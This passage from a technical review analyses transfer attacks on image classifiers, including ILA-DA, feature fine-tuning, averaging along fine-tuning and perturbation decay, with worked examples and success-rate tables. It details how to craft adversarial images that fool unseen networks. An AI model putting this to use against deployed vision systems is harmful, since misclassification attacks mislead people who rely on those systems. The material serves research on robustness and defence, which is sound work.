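Choosing the transformation with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ selects transformation i with probability exactly pᵢ. The weights s are a softened version of this choice, and the temperature τ controls how soft it is. Suppose three transformations have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The sums log pᵢ + gᵢ are then −0.70, −0.17 and −1.94, so the second transformation is chosen. The weights are 0.34, 0.57 and 0.10 at τ = 1, and 0.005, 0.995 and practically zero at τ = 0.1. Once the random numbers are drawn, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient of the attack's objective can pass back to the probabilities.

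A transfer attacker can only learn these probabilities on the source model, so the learned values may favour transformations that suit that model. I-FGSM risks the same kind of overfitting when it updates the pixels.

Shifting the perturbation also seems to help. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents LI-Boost, an add-on that uses shifted copies of the perturbation. Adding it to ILA raised the average success rate over 18 models and defences from 25.5% to 33.9%. Excluding the ResNet-50 source model, which ILA alone already fooled 90.0% of the time, the average rose from 21.7% to 30.4%. The success rate rose from 42.4% to 64.6% on DenseNet-121, but by only 0.4 points on an adversarially trained model.

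### The reversed image

The baseline's change to the image raises the loss, so an equal change in the opposite direction should lower it and make the source model more confident of the correct label. ILA-DA therefore replaces the clean image x in the guide with the reversed image 2x − x′. A pixel value that the baseline raised from 120 to 126 becomes 114 in the reversed image. The attacker can compute this image directly from x and x′, without another gradient search.

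There is separate evidence that such images are easier to classify. Dong (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend*, measured accuracy at negative attack strengths, where the perturbation is designed to lower the loss, and found that correct classification became more likely. Dong made these perturbations by a different method, though, and simple reversal works as well only if the loss is roughly linear between 2x − x′ and x′.

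Reversal lengthens the guide. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (2, 1) for the clean image and (5, 5) for x′. ILA's guide is (3, 4), of length 5. If the layer is linear, the activations for the reversed image are (−1, −3), and the new guide is

(5, 5) − (−1, −3) = (6, 8)

which is twice as long. But it points in exactly the same direction, so the sign steps would produce exactly the same image. The reference image in the other bracket of the dot product makes no difference either, because it does not depend on x″ and drops out of the gradient. Any benefit of the reversed image on its own must therefore come from nonlinearity in the lower layers.

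If the layer ends in a ReLU, its activations cannot be negative, so the reversed image gives (0, 0) instead of (−1, −3). The guide becomes (5, 5), about 8 degrees away from (3, 4). The first activation now counts as much as the second because it was higher on the clean image and could fall further before reaching zero.

In a smooth layer, the reversed image brings the guide closer to the layer's linear response at the clean image. Write δ for x′ − x and D for the derivatives of the activations at x. The ordinary guide, F_l(x + δ) − F_l(x), equals Dδ plus an error that grows with the square of δ. In the reversed guide, F_l(x + δ) − F_l(x − δ), the squared terms cancel, which leaves 2Dδ and a much smaller error. This could help transfer if networks agree more at the clean image than further along the attack, as Li and colleagues found for input gradients. That is a guess, however, and the cancellation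 fails where ReLUs switch on or off between the two images.

### A guide that moves

ILA assumes that x″ will transfer better than x′, yet it takes directions from x′ until the end. ILA-DA instead replaces the guide image at each step with

λx″ + (1 − λ)x′

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Both images are within the budget, so the blend is too.

Take a linear layer again, with the guide v = (3, 4), and suppose the search has reached an x″ whose feature perturbation is (9, 2). With λ = 0.5, the guide moves to

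0.5 × (9, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (6, 3)

With the original guide, (9, 2) scored only slightly higher than (3.9, 5.2), which lies along v. With the new guide, they score 60 and 39, so interpolation turns a small gap into a large one. This is useful if the refinement stage has found a direction that other networks share, but if that direction is peculiar to the source network, interpolation will push the perturbation further along it.

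The gradient shows what the blend amounts to. With Δ for the feature perturbation of x″, and the guide held constant while the attacker differentiates, the pixel gradient in the linear case is

(1 − λ) · Dᵀv + λ · DᵀΔ

The first part is ILA's gradient, and the second is the gradient that the size-only attack of Naseer and colleagues follows. Interpolation therefore adds a direct push for distance to ILA's push along the guide, and λ sets the mixture. At λ = 1, the baseline's direction would matter only through its influence on the path so far.

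Here the length of the reversed guide can matter after all. If the reversed image still comes from the original x′, the combined guide in the example is

(6, 3) + (3, 4) = (9, 7)

The baseline's direction now has three times the weight of the current one, instead of equal weight. The guide turns about 15 degrees from v, compared with 27 for interpolation alone. Reversal would then reduce how far interpolation turns the guide, and testing each addition separately would not reveal its full effect.

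### How well the additions work

On ImageNet, ILA-DA fooled nine undefended models 84.5% of the time on average. According to the paper's abstract, this is 19.5% better than ILA and 4.7% better than the best earlier attack. ILA's rate was therefore 65.0% if those figures are percentage points, or about 70.7% if they are relative improvements. Either way, ILA-DA removed roughly half of ILA's failures, whereas ILA++ removed less than a tenth of them in its own ImageNet tests. The models and settings differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a changing search helps ILA more than a better fixed guide does.

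The thesis reports higher averages for Aug-ILA on nine undefended models, 87.84% at a budget of 0.03 and 96.99% at 0.05. These figures don't show that the older version is stronger, since a different baseline attack or set of victims could easily explain the three-point difference. ILA-DA also did better than existing attacks on defended models, which use training or preprocessing meant to resist adversarial images. Combining it with more advanced attacks improved the results further.

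Yan also used Aug-ILA as a defence. After adversarially training a model with an existing method, Yan trained it further on Aug-ILA images, which raised its robustness by up to 5%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested ILA-DA on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2023). The table gives success rates in percent on four of their seven victim models and the average over all seven. ViT-S and Swin-T are vision transformers.

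| Source | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-S | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.29 | 70.58 | 33.42 | 43.97 | 56.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.98 | 78.23 | 35.78 | 45.21 | 62.43 |
| VGG-16 | 52.59 | 91.66 | 32.34 | 51.42 | 62.97 |

These averages are well below the ImageNet figure. Transformers explain part of the difference, but ILA-DA was also less effective against some convolutional networks. Images made using VGG-16 fooled MobileNet-v2 almost every time but DenseNet-121 only about half the time. The test has no result for plain ILA, so we can't tell from it how much the three additions contributed.

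Yang and colleagues mainly aimed to improve the source model. They trained it to imitate the outputs and input gradients of four other networks, which raised ILA-DA's averages to between 78.78% and 81.70%. The averages still rise by 15.7 to 19.4 points without Inception-v3 and Swin-T, two victims that might have inflated the gain because they had also served as teachers. This suggests that changing the source model can matter about as much as changing the search.

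The ILA-DA experiments used only convolutional source models, because the researchers considered transformers unsuitable for an attack that needs a feature map from a chosen layer. This seems to be a practical obstacle more than a fundamental one, since ILA needs only two sets of activations of the same size to subtract, and transformer blocks produce those too.

### Refining a targeted attack

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, point out that an untargeted attack is like a targeted attack aimed at the easiest label, so targeted attacks are harder by definition. Targeted attacks also take much longer. Zeng and colleagues run theirs for 200 steps, while the untargeted baselines above typically run for ten.

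One reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the target label becomes more probable. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient at the target's logit (its score before the softmax) is a hundredth of its maximum, even though the image may still be far from fooling another network. The Logit attack avoids this by raising the target's logit directly, so the gradient at that logit doesn't shrink.

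ILA works for targeted attacks without modification, provided a targeted attack produced x′. The guide then contains every change the baseline made on the way to the target label, including side effects. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* that intermediate-layer attacks are poorly suited to targeted work, because ILA needs an existing adversarial image and other methods, such as the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), weight features by their importance to the true label rather than the target label.

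Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024) had already dealt with the second objection. Their feature-space fine-tuning, or FFT, starts from a finished targeted image and spends a few more steps strengthening the features that favour the target class while weakening those that favour the original class. It runs as follows:

1. Run a targeted baseline to get x′.
2. Make copies of x′ with random pixels masked, and add up the gradients of the target's logit with respect to layer l's activations. Scale the sum to length 1 and call it a_t.
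3. Do the same for the original class, using masked copies of the clean image, to get a_o.
4. Form the guide w = a_t − β · a_o, with β = 0.2.
5. Starting from x′, change the pixels within the budget to increase w · F_l(x″).

The masks are meant to average out details that affect only the source model. A feature that supports the target class no matter which pixels are masked is more likely to influence another network as well.

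ILA and FFT both maximize a linear function of the activations. FFT omits F_l(x), but subtracting a constant wouldn't change the search. ILA takes its coefficients from the change in activations that the baseline attack caused, while FFT takes them from gradients that measure how much each activation matters to the two labels.

Suppose the baseline raised two activations, the first by 4 and the second by 1. The first supports only the original class and rose as a side effect, while the second supports only the target class. ILA's guide is (4, 1), so it pushes hardest on the activation that works against the attack. With a_t = (0, 1) and a_o = (1, 0), FFT's guide is (−0.2, 1), which pushes the second activation up and the first slightly down. ILA's guide can also be the better one, because an activation may have a large gradient but hardly respond to any pixel change within the budget. ILA's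 guide would give that activation little weight, since the baseline barely moved it.

With ResNet-50 as the source and cross-entropy as the baseline's loss, 200 steps of the baseline alone made Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and VGG16 predict the chosen label in 3.9%, 44.9% and 30.5% of cases. Shortening the baseline to 160 steps and adding ten steps of FFT raised these rates to 9.0%, 60.4% and 49.3%. Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024) caution on their code page, *TA feature FT*, that the final strength depends mainly on the baseline, so a fair comparison uses the same baseline with and without FFT.

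### Averaging along the path

FFT returns the last image of its search. In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues proposed averaging the images produced during the search instead, a method they call averaging along fine-tuning (AaF). The idea comes from network training, where averaging the weights from several late stages often gives a model that generalizes better. If transfer to other classifiers is analogous to generalization, averaging adversarial images might improve it in the same way.

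After five warm-up steps, AaF collects the images z₀, z₁, …, z_{N−1} from N further steps and combines them as

γ^(N−1) · z₀ + γ^(N−2) · z₁ + … + z_{N−1}

With γ = 0 only the last image counts, and with γ = 1 all images count equally. The experiments use γ = 0.8. The weights in the printed formula do not add up to 1. With ten images they add up to about 4.46, so the weighted sum of the images has to be divided by that to give a valid image. The last image then has a weight of 22% and the first 3%. Since every image is within the budget, the average is as well.

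Zeng and colleagues observed that FFT's images tend to circle the edge of a flat region, in which the target's score is high and changes slowly. The argument for averaging is that the average lies nearer the middle, so the target is more likely to also score highly on a different network, whose region has a slightly different position.

An example with a single pixel value z shows how this works. Suppose the source's score for the target is 10 − z², which is highest at z = 0, and the search takes steps of size 2. It may end up jumping between 1 and −1 forever, with a score of 9 each time. Now suppose the victim's score is 10 − (z − 1)², which is highest at z = 1. On the victim, an endpoint of 1 scores 10 and an endpoint of −1 scores 6, so the mean is 8. The average image, at z = 0, scores 9. That is lower than the better endpoint's score, but the images in these experiments have 268,203 values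 each, and an endpoint is unlikely to land on the better side for most of them.

The jumping in this example comes from the fixed step size, and smaller steps at the end would also stop it. Zeng and colleagues used a step of 2 out of 255, so smaller final steps may give some of AaF's advantage without averaging.

The paper's direct evidence for the flat region is a set of contour plots. Each shows an ensemble of victim models' logit for the target class on the plane through x′, the FFT image and the AaF image. The AaF image is closer to the centre of the region where this logit is high. The plots cover two of 268,203 directions, so they illustrate the argument but don't establish that the region is flat in general.

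The success rates are stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, random target labels, a budget of 16 out of 255 and four networks, each used as the source for attacks on the other three. The baselines all included momentum and random image transformations but differed in their loss. Margin rescales the logits to keep the gradient from vanishing, SH also suppresses other high-confidence labels, and SU favours perturbations that work on different parts of the image. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in percent, over the twelve source-victim pairs.

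| Baseline | No refinement | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| Logit | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| Margin | 21.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| SH | 23.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| SU | 24.3 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 31.5 |

AaF did best with every baseline, beating FFT by 1.7 to 5.1 points and ILA by 2.7 to 7.7, but ILA alone achieved about half to two thirds of AaF's improvement over no refinement. FFT's more elaborate guide added only 0.9 to 2.6 points to ILA's result, nearly all of it from sources other than ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, ILA and FFT were within half a point of each other on average. With Inception-v3, a poor source for targeted attacks, ILA reached 5.0% and FFT 7.4%.

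Averaging accounts for only part of AaF's lead over FFT. AaF also masks whole patches of the image where FFT masks single pixels, and it smooths the gradients so that neighbouring activations receive similar weights. The main comparison changes the masking, smoothing and averaging together. Running AaF with γ = 0 would separate the effect of the new guide from that of averaging, but the main results don't include this test.

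Refinement helped much less when the source was a robust ResNet-50 (one given mild adversarial training) and the victim was DenseNet121. Four of the five baselines already made DenseNet121 predict the chosen label about 80% of the time without refinement. FFT lowered those four results by 1.2 to 4.1 points, while AaF changed them by between −0.3 and +1.4 points. On Inception-v3 and VGG16, where the baselines had more room to improve, AaF raised every result.

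Zeng and colleagues also compared AaF with two attacks that train a separate network to generate the perturbations. One of them, TTP, needs a new generator for every combination of source and target label. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16, TTP averaged 64.9% over ten target labels and three victims, and SH with AaF averaged 60.9%. TTP's lead came from Inception-v3, where it reached 39.8% and SH with AaF reached 24.4%. At a budget of 8, SH with AaF led by 33.0% to 29.5%. Zeng and colleagues say this is because the generators rely on recognizable patterns from the target class, which are hard to fit into a small budget.

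## Perturbation decay: one search instead of two

ILA-DA and AaF change the second search, but both still start from an image that a baseline attack made. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed removing the second search. Maximizing a projection lets the feature perturbation turn away from the guide, as Huang and colleagues had intended. Li and colleagues argued that this is harmful because adversarial perturbations are fragile, and a direction close to an effective one may be much less effective.

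### How far ILA strays from its guide

Li and colleagues ran their test on two VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10, a source and a victim, which had identical layers up to layer l and different heads. Because the lower layers were the same, both heads received the same change in layer l's activations. The researchers used ten steps of I-FGSM to produce the guide, then measured both networks' loss for feature perturbations that varied in their projection onto the guide and their angle to it.

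Among perturbations with similar projections onto the guide, those at a larger angle to it produced a lower loss on the victim, even though they were longer. A perturbation at a larger angle needs more length to reach the same projection. ILA's own result, at about 26 degrees from the guide (a cosine of about 0.90), was already less effective than shorter perturbations exactly along the guide.

That is a weakness in the projection as a score, but the victim in this test was unusual. A real victim has its own lower layers, and the baseline's direction may be partly overfitted to the source's lower layers. Deviating from the guide could then help, as Huang and colleagues expected. Li and colleagues also don't say how they chose the directions that deviated from the guide. This matters because two perturbations can have the same cosine with the guide while one raises the loss and the other leaves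 it unchanged.

A two-stage attack fixes the guide before the attacker knows how far the activations can move in that direction. This limits the obvious remedy, which is to move the activations as far as possible along the guide and nowhere else. There may be no image within the pixel budget that produces a perturbation twice as long as the guide in that direction.

### Attacking the head with a shrunken perturbation

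Intermediate-level perturbation decay, or ILPD, avoids this by working backwards. The attacker assumes that the final feature perturbation is γ times too long, divides it by γ, and looks for an image whose shrunken perturbation still raises the loss. The search maximizes

J( head( F_l(x) + (F_l(x″) − F_l(x))/γ ), y )

over all images x″ within the budget, where J is the classification loss for the head's output. With γ = 10, the head receives a blend of 90% clean activations and 10% adversarial ones. The attack runs as follows:

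1. Compute F_l(x) and set x″ = x.
2. Compute F_l(x″) and the blend z = F_l(x) + (F_l(x″) − F_l(x))/γ.
3. Feed z to the head and compute q, the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
4. Backpropagate q through the lower layers at x″. The pixel gradient is Dᵀq/γ, where D again holds the derivatives of layer l's activations.
5. Move each pixel value one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, clip the result and return to step 2.

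The sign operation removes the factor 1/γ, so ILPD differs from I-FGSM only in the point at which it evaluates the head's gradient. At γ = 1 that point is F_l(x″), and the attack is ordinary I-FGSM. As γ goes to infinity, z stays at the clean activations and q never changes. ILPD then becomes ILA with the clean gradient as its guide, which is roughly how Li and colleagues interpret ILA.

Other attacks from 2023 also blend in clean activations, but for different reasons. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) mixes stored clean activations into convolutional and fully connected layers at random, so that a targeted attack has to succeed against competing features. *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) mixes them into the later layers to vary the features without changing the network's predictions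 much. ILPD instead mixes them into a single layer at a fixed ratio.

If a perturbation still fools the head after being shrunk, the full perturbation in the real image must be large. Suppose layer l has two activations, the feature perturbation is (a, b), and the head switches to a wrong label once 3a + 4b exceeds 10. The shortest perturbation that reaches this boundary is (1.2, 1.6), of length 2. With γ = 5, the head receives only a fifth of the perturbation, so the image has to change the activations by (6, 8), of length 10, to reach the boundary. If the attack succeeds, the finished image therefore moves the activations five times as far as is necessary to change the label.

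However, ILPD does not necessarily move them further than I-FGSM would. I-FGSM also continues past the boundary, because the cross-entropy loss keeps rising beyond it. If the head in the example is linear and has only two classes, q points along (3, 4) wherever the attacker evaluates it. The two attacks then take the same sign steps and produce the same image for any γ. Any advantage of ILPD must come from nonlinear operations in the head or from having more than two classes, because the direction of q depends on z only in those cases.

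### What exact alignment amounts to

Li and colleagues write that ILPD guarantees a perturbation that follows its guide exactly and is larger than the guide. This is true by definition, because what they call the guide is a shrunken copy of the perturbation. An I-FGSM perturbation also points in the same direction as a fifth of itself, so the alignment can't explain why ILPD images transfer better. The objective is useful because it favours directions that raise the head's loss even when the perturbation is small.

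A perturbation that works when small may also fail at full size. Take a direction in feature space and let s be the distance that the activations move along it. Suppose the wrong label's lead over the correct one is

s − 1 − 2 · max(0, s − 3)

where the last term comes from a ReLU that switches on at s = 3. At s = 2 the lead is 1, and the head chooses the wrong label. With γ = 5, the finished image has s = 10, where the lead is 10 − 1 − 14 = −5. The source model would classify that image correctly even though a fifth of its perturbation fooled the head. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a milder form. They note that in a nonlinear head, a perturbation γ times as long need not give γ times the loss, and that this becomes harder to ensure when γ is far above 10. In their main experiments they kept γ between 2 and 10.

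In practice the full perturbation usually works. The victim's average loss was 4.54 on ILPD images and 4.08 on ILA images, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 1.1% and 1.7% for the correct label. ILPD's feature perturbations were smaller than ILA's, so their size doesn't explain the higher loss, and ILPD probably found better directions.

### How the source and victim gradients drift apart

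Li and colleagues' second explanation is more informative because it concerns the head's gradient, the only thing ILPD changes. If the source and the victim had the same input gradients at every step, an attack on one would work equally well on the other. To measure how far the gradients diverge, they ran I-FGSM on ten source-victim pairs of VGG-19 networks. They used 100 steps, each a hundredth of the budget, so no pixel value could reach its limit before the last step. The cosine similarity between the two gradients fell after the first few steps.

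In a network with ReLUs, the input gradient is a product of three parts:

- the derivatives of the lower layers
- the weights of the upper layers, combined with masks that record which ReLUs are on
- the gradient at the outputs, which depends on the predicted probabilities

Li and colleagues excluded the lower layers, making the usual assumption that networks share them. They computed the source's gradient with the victim's masks, with the victim's output gradient, or with both. An attacker could not do this without the victim's weights, but the experiment shows which differences between the networks affect transfer. Replacing either part improved transfer considerably. Replacing the output gradient helped more in the early steps, but replacing the masks helped slightly more at the end.

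The attacker optimizes the image on the source, so the source's predictions go wrong sooner than the victim's. This makes the two models' output gradients differ, so the next step suits the victim less well and the predictions move further apart. Li and colleagues suggest that this forms a vicious circle.

It is more puzzling that one network's masks helped in the other. Units at the same position in two separately trained networks generally have different roles, so the masks should be of little use. The result suggests that the units in these pairs did correspond to some extent, perhaps because the networks had a common origin. Li and colleagues don't describe how they trained the pairs, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for unrelated networks.

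ILPD interrupts the circle by evaluating the head's gradient at a less adversarial point, where the source's predictions are less wrong and so probably closer to the victim's. The three-class classifier from the discussion of ILA's guide can illustrate this. It predicts (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for the clean image and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the attacked one, and the first class is correct. If the scores before the softmax change in proportion to the feature perturbation, a tenth of that perturbation gives about (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). The output gradients are

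- I-FGSM: (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05)
- ILPD with γ = 10: (−0.15, 0.10, 0.05)

I-FGSM now pushes almost entirely towards the second class, while ILPD still gives the third class half as much weight as the second. Suppose the same image has affected the victim less, so the victim predicts (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The victim's output gradient is then (−0.40, 0.25, 0.15), about 3 degrees from ILPD's and 19 degrees from I-FGSM's.

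The measurements are consistent with this account. With ILPD, the input gradients of the source and victim stayed closer together, especially after the first 20 steps, and the masks and predicted probabilities also matched better. At step 100, ILPD's success rate was 4.00 percentage points higher than I-FGSM's.

Four points is a modest gain, though. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which also attacked one VGG-19 from another, ILPD raised the success rate from 71.18% to 83.52%. That experiment ran 100 steps of 1/255, although four are enough to use up the budget of 4/255. It also tuned γ and added noise to the clean image. These differences probably account for some of the larger gain, so the alignment experiment may not explain all of it.

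*S⁴ST* (2024), a later work on targeted attacks, supports the idea of drift with different evidence. It finds that a source model and unseen models are highly aligned on the clean image and that ordinary gradient steps quickly misalign them. Its measure of alignment also predicted how well the attacks transferred. But its remedy is to transform the image, so it supports the idea of drift more than it supports using perturbation decay to fix it.

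Li and colleagues use the same decomposition to compare ILPD with LinBP. LinBP in effect treats every upper ReLU as on, so the masks no longer contribute to the difference between the networks, but it keeps the source's output gradient. ILPD changes both the masks and this gradient, since the masks and the predictions depend on z.

ILPD also differs from attacks that follow one fixed direction. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing feature-level attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space, however many steps they take in pixel space. This describes ILA well, because its guide is fixed. ILPD recomputes q at every step, so its direction can change, although with γ = 10 it changes slowly because z never moves far from the clean activations. P2FA perturbs the features several times and then searches for pixels that reproduce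 the result.

### Choosing γ and the layer

Every tested value of γ above 1 beat I-FGSM on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The best value was 10 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 10/3 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 10 was the largest value tested, so a larger one might do better.

Li and colleagues compared these values on the same victim models that they used for their main results, which an attacker without access to the victims could not do. Their experiments with other source models are a stricter test, in which they fixed γ at 10 and always split the network after its second block, but used the best-performing layer for ILA++ and for NAA. NAA, the neuron attribution-based attack, weights each activation in a middle layer by its estimated contribution to the output. The table gives average success rates in percent over twelve ImageNet victims at a budget of 8/255. Three of the sources are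 vision transformers, and Mixer-B is built from multilayer perceptrons.

| Source | ILA++ | NAA | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 29.84 | 43.52 | **46.63** |
| DeiT-B | 23.66 | 35.35 | **44.28** |
| Mixer-B | 20.81 | 35.93 | **41.72** |
| Swin-B | 13.23 | 21.41 | **36.77** |

ILPD had the best average with every source, so its advantage doesn't depend on tuning γ for each network. Its lead was smallest with ViT-B, where NAA beat it on four of the seven convolutional victims from the older families, including DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. The experiments show that intermediate-level attacks can use transformers as source models, which the ILA-DA paper considered unsuitable.

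ILPD is much less sensitive to the choice of layer than ILA was in the early CIFAR-10 sweeps. Li and colleagues tried each position in ResNet-50, starting from the stem (the layers before the first residual block). Each of the first eleven positions gave an average success rate above 53% on the ImageNet victims, compared with 57.06% at the position they used for their main results. The stem gave 53.12%, which was higher than any competing attack in their main comparison. ILPD also beat ILA++, NAA and LinBP at every position, with the largest margins in the lower layers.

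The result for the stem is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack depends on a middle layer. The stem is little more than a convolution, normalization, a ReLU and pooling. If it were exactly linear, shrinking the change in its activations by a factor of ten would be the same as shrinking the change in the pixels by that factor. With a budget of 8/255, ILPD would then compute all its gradients at images within 0.8/255 of the clean one. Its steps would be almost the same as the first step of FGSM, repeated until the budget ran out.

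Added noise may explain why it does so much better than that. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the clean image at every step of their main experiments, because the versions of ILA++ and NAA they compared against also randomize it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale, or about 13 out of 255, which is larger than the perturbation budget. The clean activations have most of the weight in the blend, so each step uses the gradient at a different noisy point. Averaging over such points could improve transfer by itself, much as random resizing does.

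If the tests of γ used the same noise, they varied the effect of the noise along with the decay. At γ = 1 the clean activations have no weight, so the noise has no effect, while at γ = 10 its effect is large. Running ILPD without noise would show how much of the gain comes from the decay, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The noise is less of a concern in the comparison with ILA++ and NAA, which had their own randomization.

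### Combining ILPD with other attacks

ILPD only changes how the attacker computes the gradient, so it works with other update rules and with random changes to the image. On the same thirteen ImageNet victims, adding ILPD raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 28.57% to 59.84%, and that of Admix, which mixes other images into the input, from 35.59% to 60.28%. The combination with DI²-FGSM did best, at 63.23%, compared with 46.88% for DI²-FGSM alone.

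The success rates of the three attacks differed by up to 18 points without ILPD but by less than 4 with it, so most of each combination's success comes from ILPD. Random resizing still added 6 points to the 57.06% that ILPD achieved alone, with larger gains on the transformers. On BEiT-B, for example, the success rate rose from 25.12% to 37.70%, whereas on a second ResNet-50 it rose only from 83.96% to 85.26%.

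ILPD was one of 35 attacks that Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) combined with the skip gradient method in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*. The method weakens the gradient through a network's residual modules and favours its skip connections. Adding it improved transfer in almost all cases.

In exchange, the attacker can no longer improve an existing adversarial image. Li and colleagues presented ILA++ in 2020 as a way to improve images from any baseline attack, as ILA does. ILPD starts from the clean image, makes no use of x′ and, unlike ILA's refinement stage, needs the correct label at every step. Combining ILPD with MI-FGSM therefore means running a new attack with MI-FGSM's update rule, not refining images that MI-FGSM has already produced. An attacker who has only a finished image from an attack such as C&W can refine it with ILA but would have to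 start over to use ILPD. An ILPD image could also serve as x′ for ILA to refine, but Li and colleagues don't report trying this.

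## How much the gain depends on the baseline attack

ILPD works without a separate baseline image, but ILA and its other successors need one, so the attacker must choose which baseline attack to run, for how many steps, and how many times. A baseline that transfers well by itself usually leads to a better final image, but the refinement stage removes much of the difference between baselines and sometimes reverses it.

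### Four baselines with the same refinement

In 2020, Li and colleagues ran four baselines on ResNet-50 and refined the results of each with ILA and ILA++. All the baselines took steps of 1/255, the refinement stage ran for 100 steps, and the budget was 0.03. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on their ten ImageNet victim models.

| Baseline | Alone | With ILA | With ILA++ | Gain from ILA | Gain from ILA++ |
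|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 | 31.20 | 35.17 |
| PGD | 29.01 | 57.64 | 60.79 | 28.63 | 31.78 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85 | 54.36 | 57.54 | 19.51 | 22.69 |
| TAP | 42.88 | 62.93 | 64.21 | 20.05 | 21.33 |

Without refinement, the best and worst baselines are 17.6 points apart. ILA narrows the gap to 8.6 points and ILA++ to 6.7. Even the worst refined result, 54.36%, is well above the best unrefined one, so in this test refining the image mattered more than the choice of baseline.

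ILA helps weaker baselines more, partly because they have more failures to fix. It also removed a larger share of their failures, 42% for I-FGSM and 40% for PGD, compared with 35% for TAP and 30% for MI-FGSM.

TAP kept some of its lead over I-FGSM, staying 6.5 points ahead after ILA and 3.8 after ILA++. It kept none of its lead in the 2019 tests on CIFAR-10, but those used smaller networks, half the budget and a tenth as many refinement steps. Switching from ILA to ILA++ also helped TAP least, adding 1.3 points compared with 3.2 to 4.0 for the other baselines. With TAP on VGG-19, ILA was ahead of ILA++ by two images in 5,000. If ILA++ helps by giving more weight to early steps that are less overfitted, it should help less with a baseline that overfits less. That would fit TAP, but not MI-FGSM, which is also meant to reduce overfitting and still gained 3.2 points.

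### Momentum improves the image but not the guide

MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM by 9.6 points without refinement, but trailed it by 2.1 points after refinement with ILA and by 2.9 points with ILA++. The order reversed on all ten victim models.

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tables show the same reversal. With ResNet18 as the source, MI-FGSM reduced SENet18's accuracy to 33.8% and I-FGSM reduced it to 44.4%. After refinement the figures were 30.6% and 27.5%, so I-FGSM was the better starting point. In all twelve pairs of source and victim, MI-FGSM led by 5.8 to 13.5 points before refinement and trailed by 0.4 to 3.1 points after it. These comparisons are not independent, because several victims receive the same images, but they cover two datasets and five source models, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

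In the 2019 experiment, Huang and colleagues used the step size that worked best for MI-FGSM on its own among the four they tested. The other three were four, seven and ten times as large. Quadrupling the step weakened the attack, raising SENet18's accuracy from 35.0% to 43.0%, close to the 45.6% under I-FGSM with the same enlarged step. A different step might still have produced a better guide for the intermediate level attack.

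Li and colleagues comment that momentum reduces overfitting to the source, but that this benefit diminishes when the images serve as guides. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that momentum and refinement have partly the same effect. Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is 3 at the first step and then alternates between −1 and 1. I-FGSM moves the value up and down in turn, so after ten steps it is back where it started. MI-FGSM follows the running sum, which alternates between 3 and 2 and never turns negative, so the value rises until it reaches the limit.

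That steadiness helps when x′ is the finished image, but the refinement stage discards the pixels of x′ and searches again with the full budget, along a direction that is already steady. With momentum, the guide also includes the effect of moving pixels that I-FGSM would have left unchanged because their gradients had no stable sign. This could explain why momentum makes the guide slightly worse, though no experiment tests it directly. It would also fit the poor results of guides from FGSM, which moves almost every pixel value by the full budget.

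### Baselines that barely transfer

Huang and colleagues also refined images from C&W and DeepFool, which transfer poorly because they keep their changes small. The table shows SENet18's accuracy, in percent, after these and the paper's other baseline attacks, with ResNet18 as the source. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Baseline | Alone | After ILA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 87.4 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
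| C&W | 85.4 | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| FGSM | 63.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| I-FGSM | 44.4 | 27.5 | 16.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8 | 30.6 | 3.2 |
| TAP | 31.6 | 28.4 | 3.2 |

SENet18's accuracy on clean images is 94.6%, so DeepFool and C&W alone lowered it only slightly. Refinement improved these two attacks the most, but they still ended 14 to 16 points behind I-FGSM, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the strength of the final attack.

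The two large drops also overstate what the guides contributed. DeepFool and C&W leave much of the perturbation budget unused, while the refinement stage can use all of it. The later tests with random guides suggest that moving the activations a long way in almost any direction would produce some of the drop. The C&W figures also probably come from only 96 images.

A baseline image can be useful without fooling the source model. ResNet18, the source, still classified 48.7% of the DeepFool images correctly, probably because Huang and colleagues clipped them to the perturbation budget, which would have undone many successful changes. Refinement lowered its accuracy to 12.9%.

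DeepFool's weaker final result must come from a worse direction rather than the small size of its perturbation, because the length of the guide has no effect on the sign steps. DeepFool moves an image toward the source's nearest decision boundary, and other networks may not have a boundary in the same place. How much this weakens the result depends on the source. With DenseNet121 as the source instead of ResNet18, refined DeepFool images left SENet18 at 29.0%, only 2.9 points behind refined I-FGSM images.

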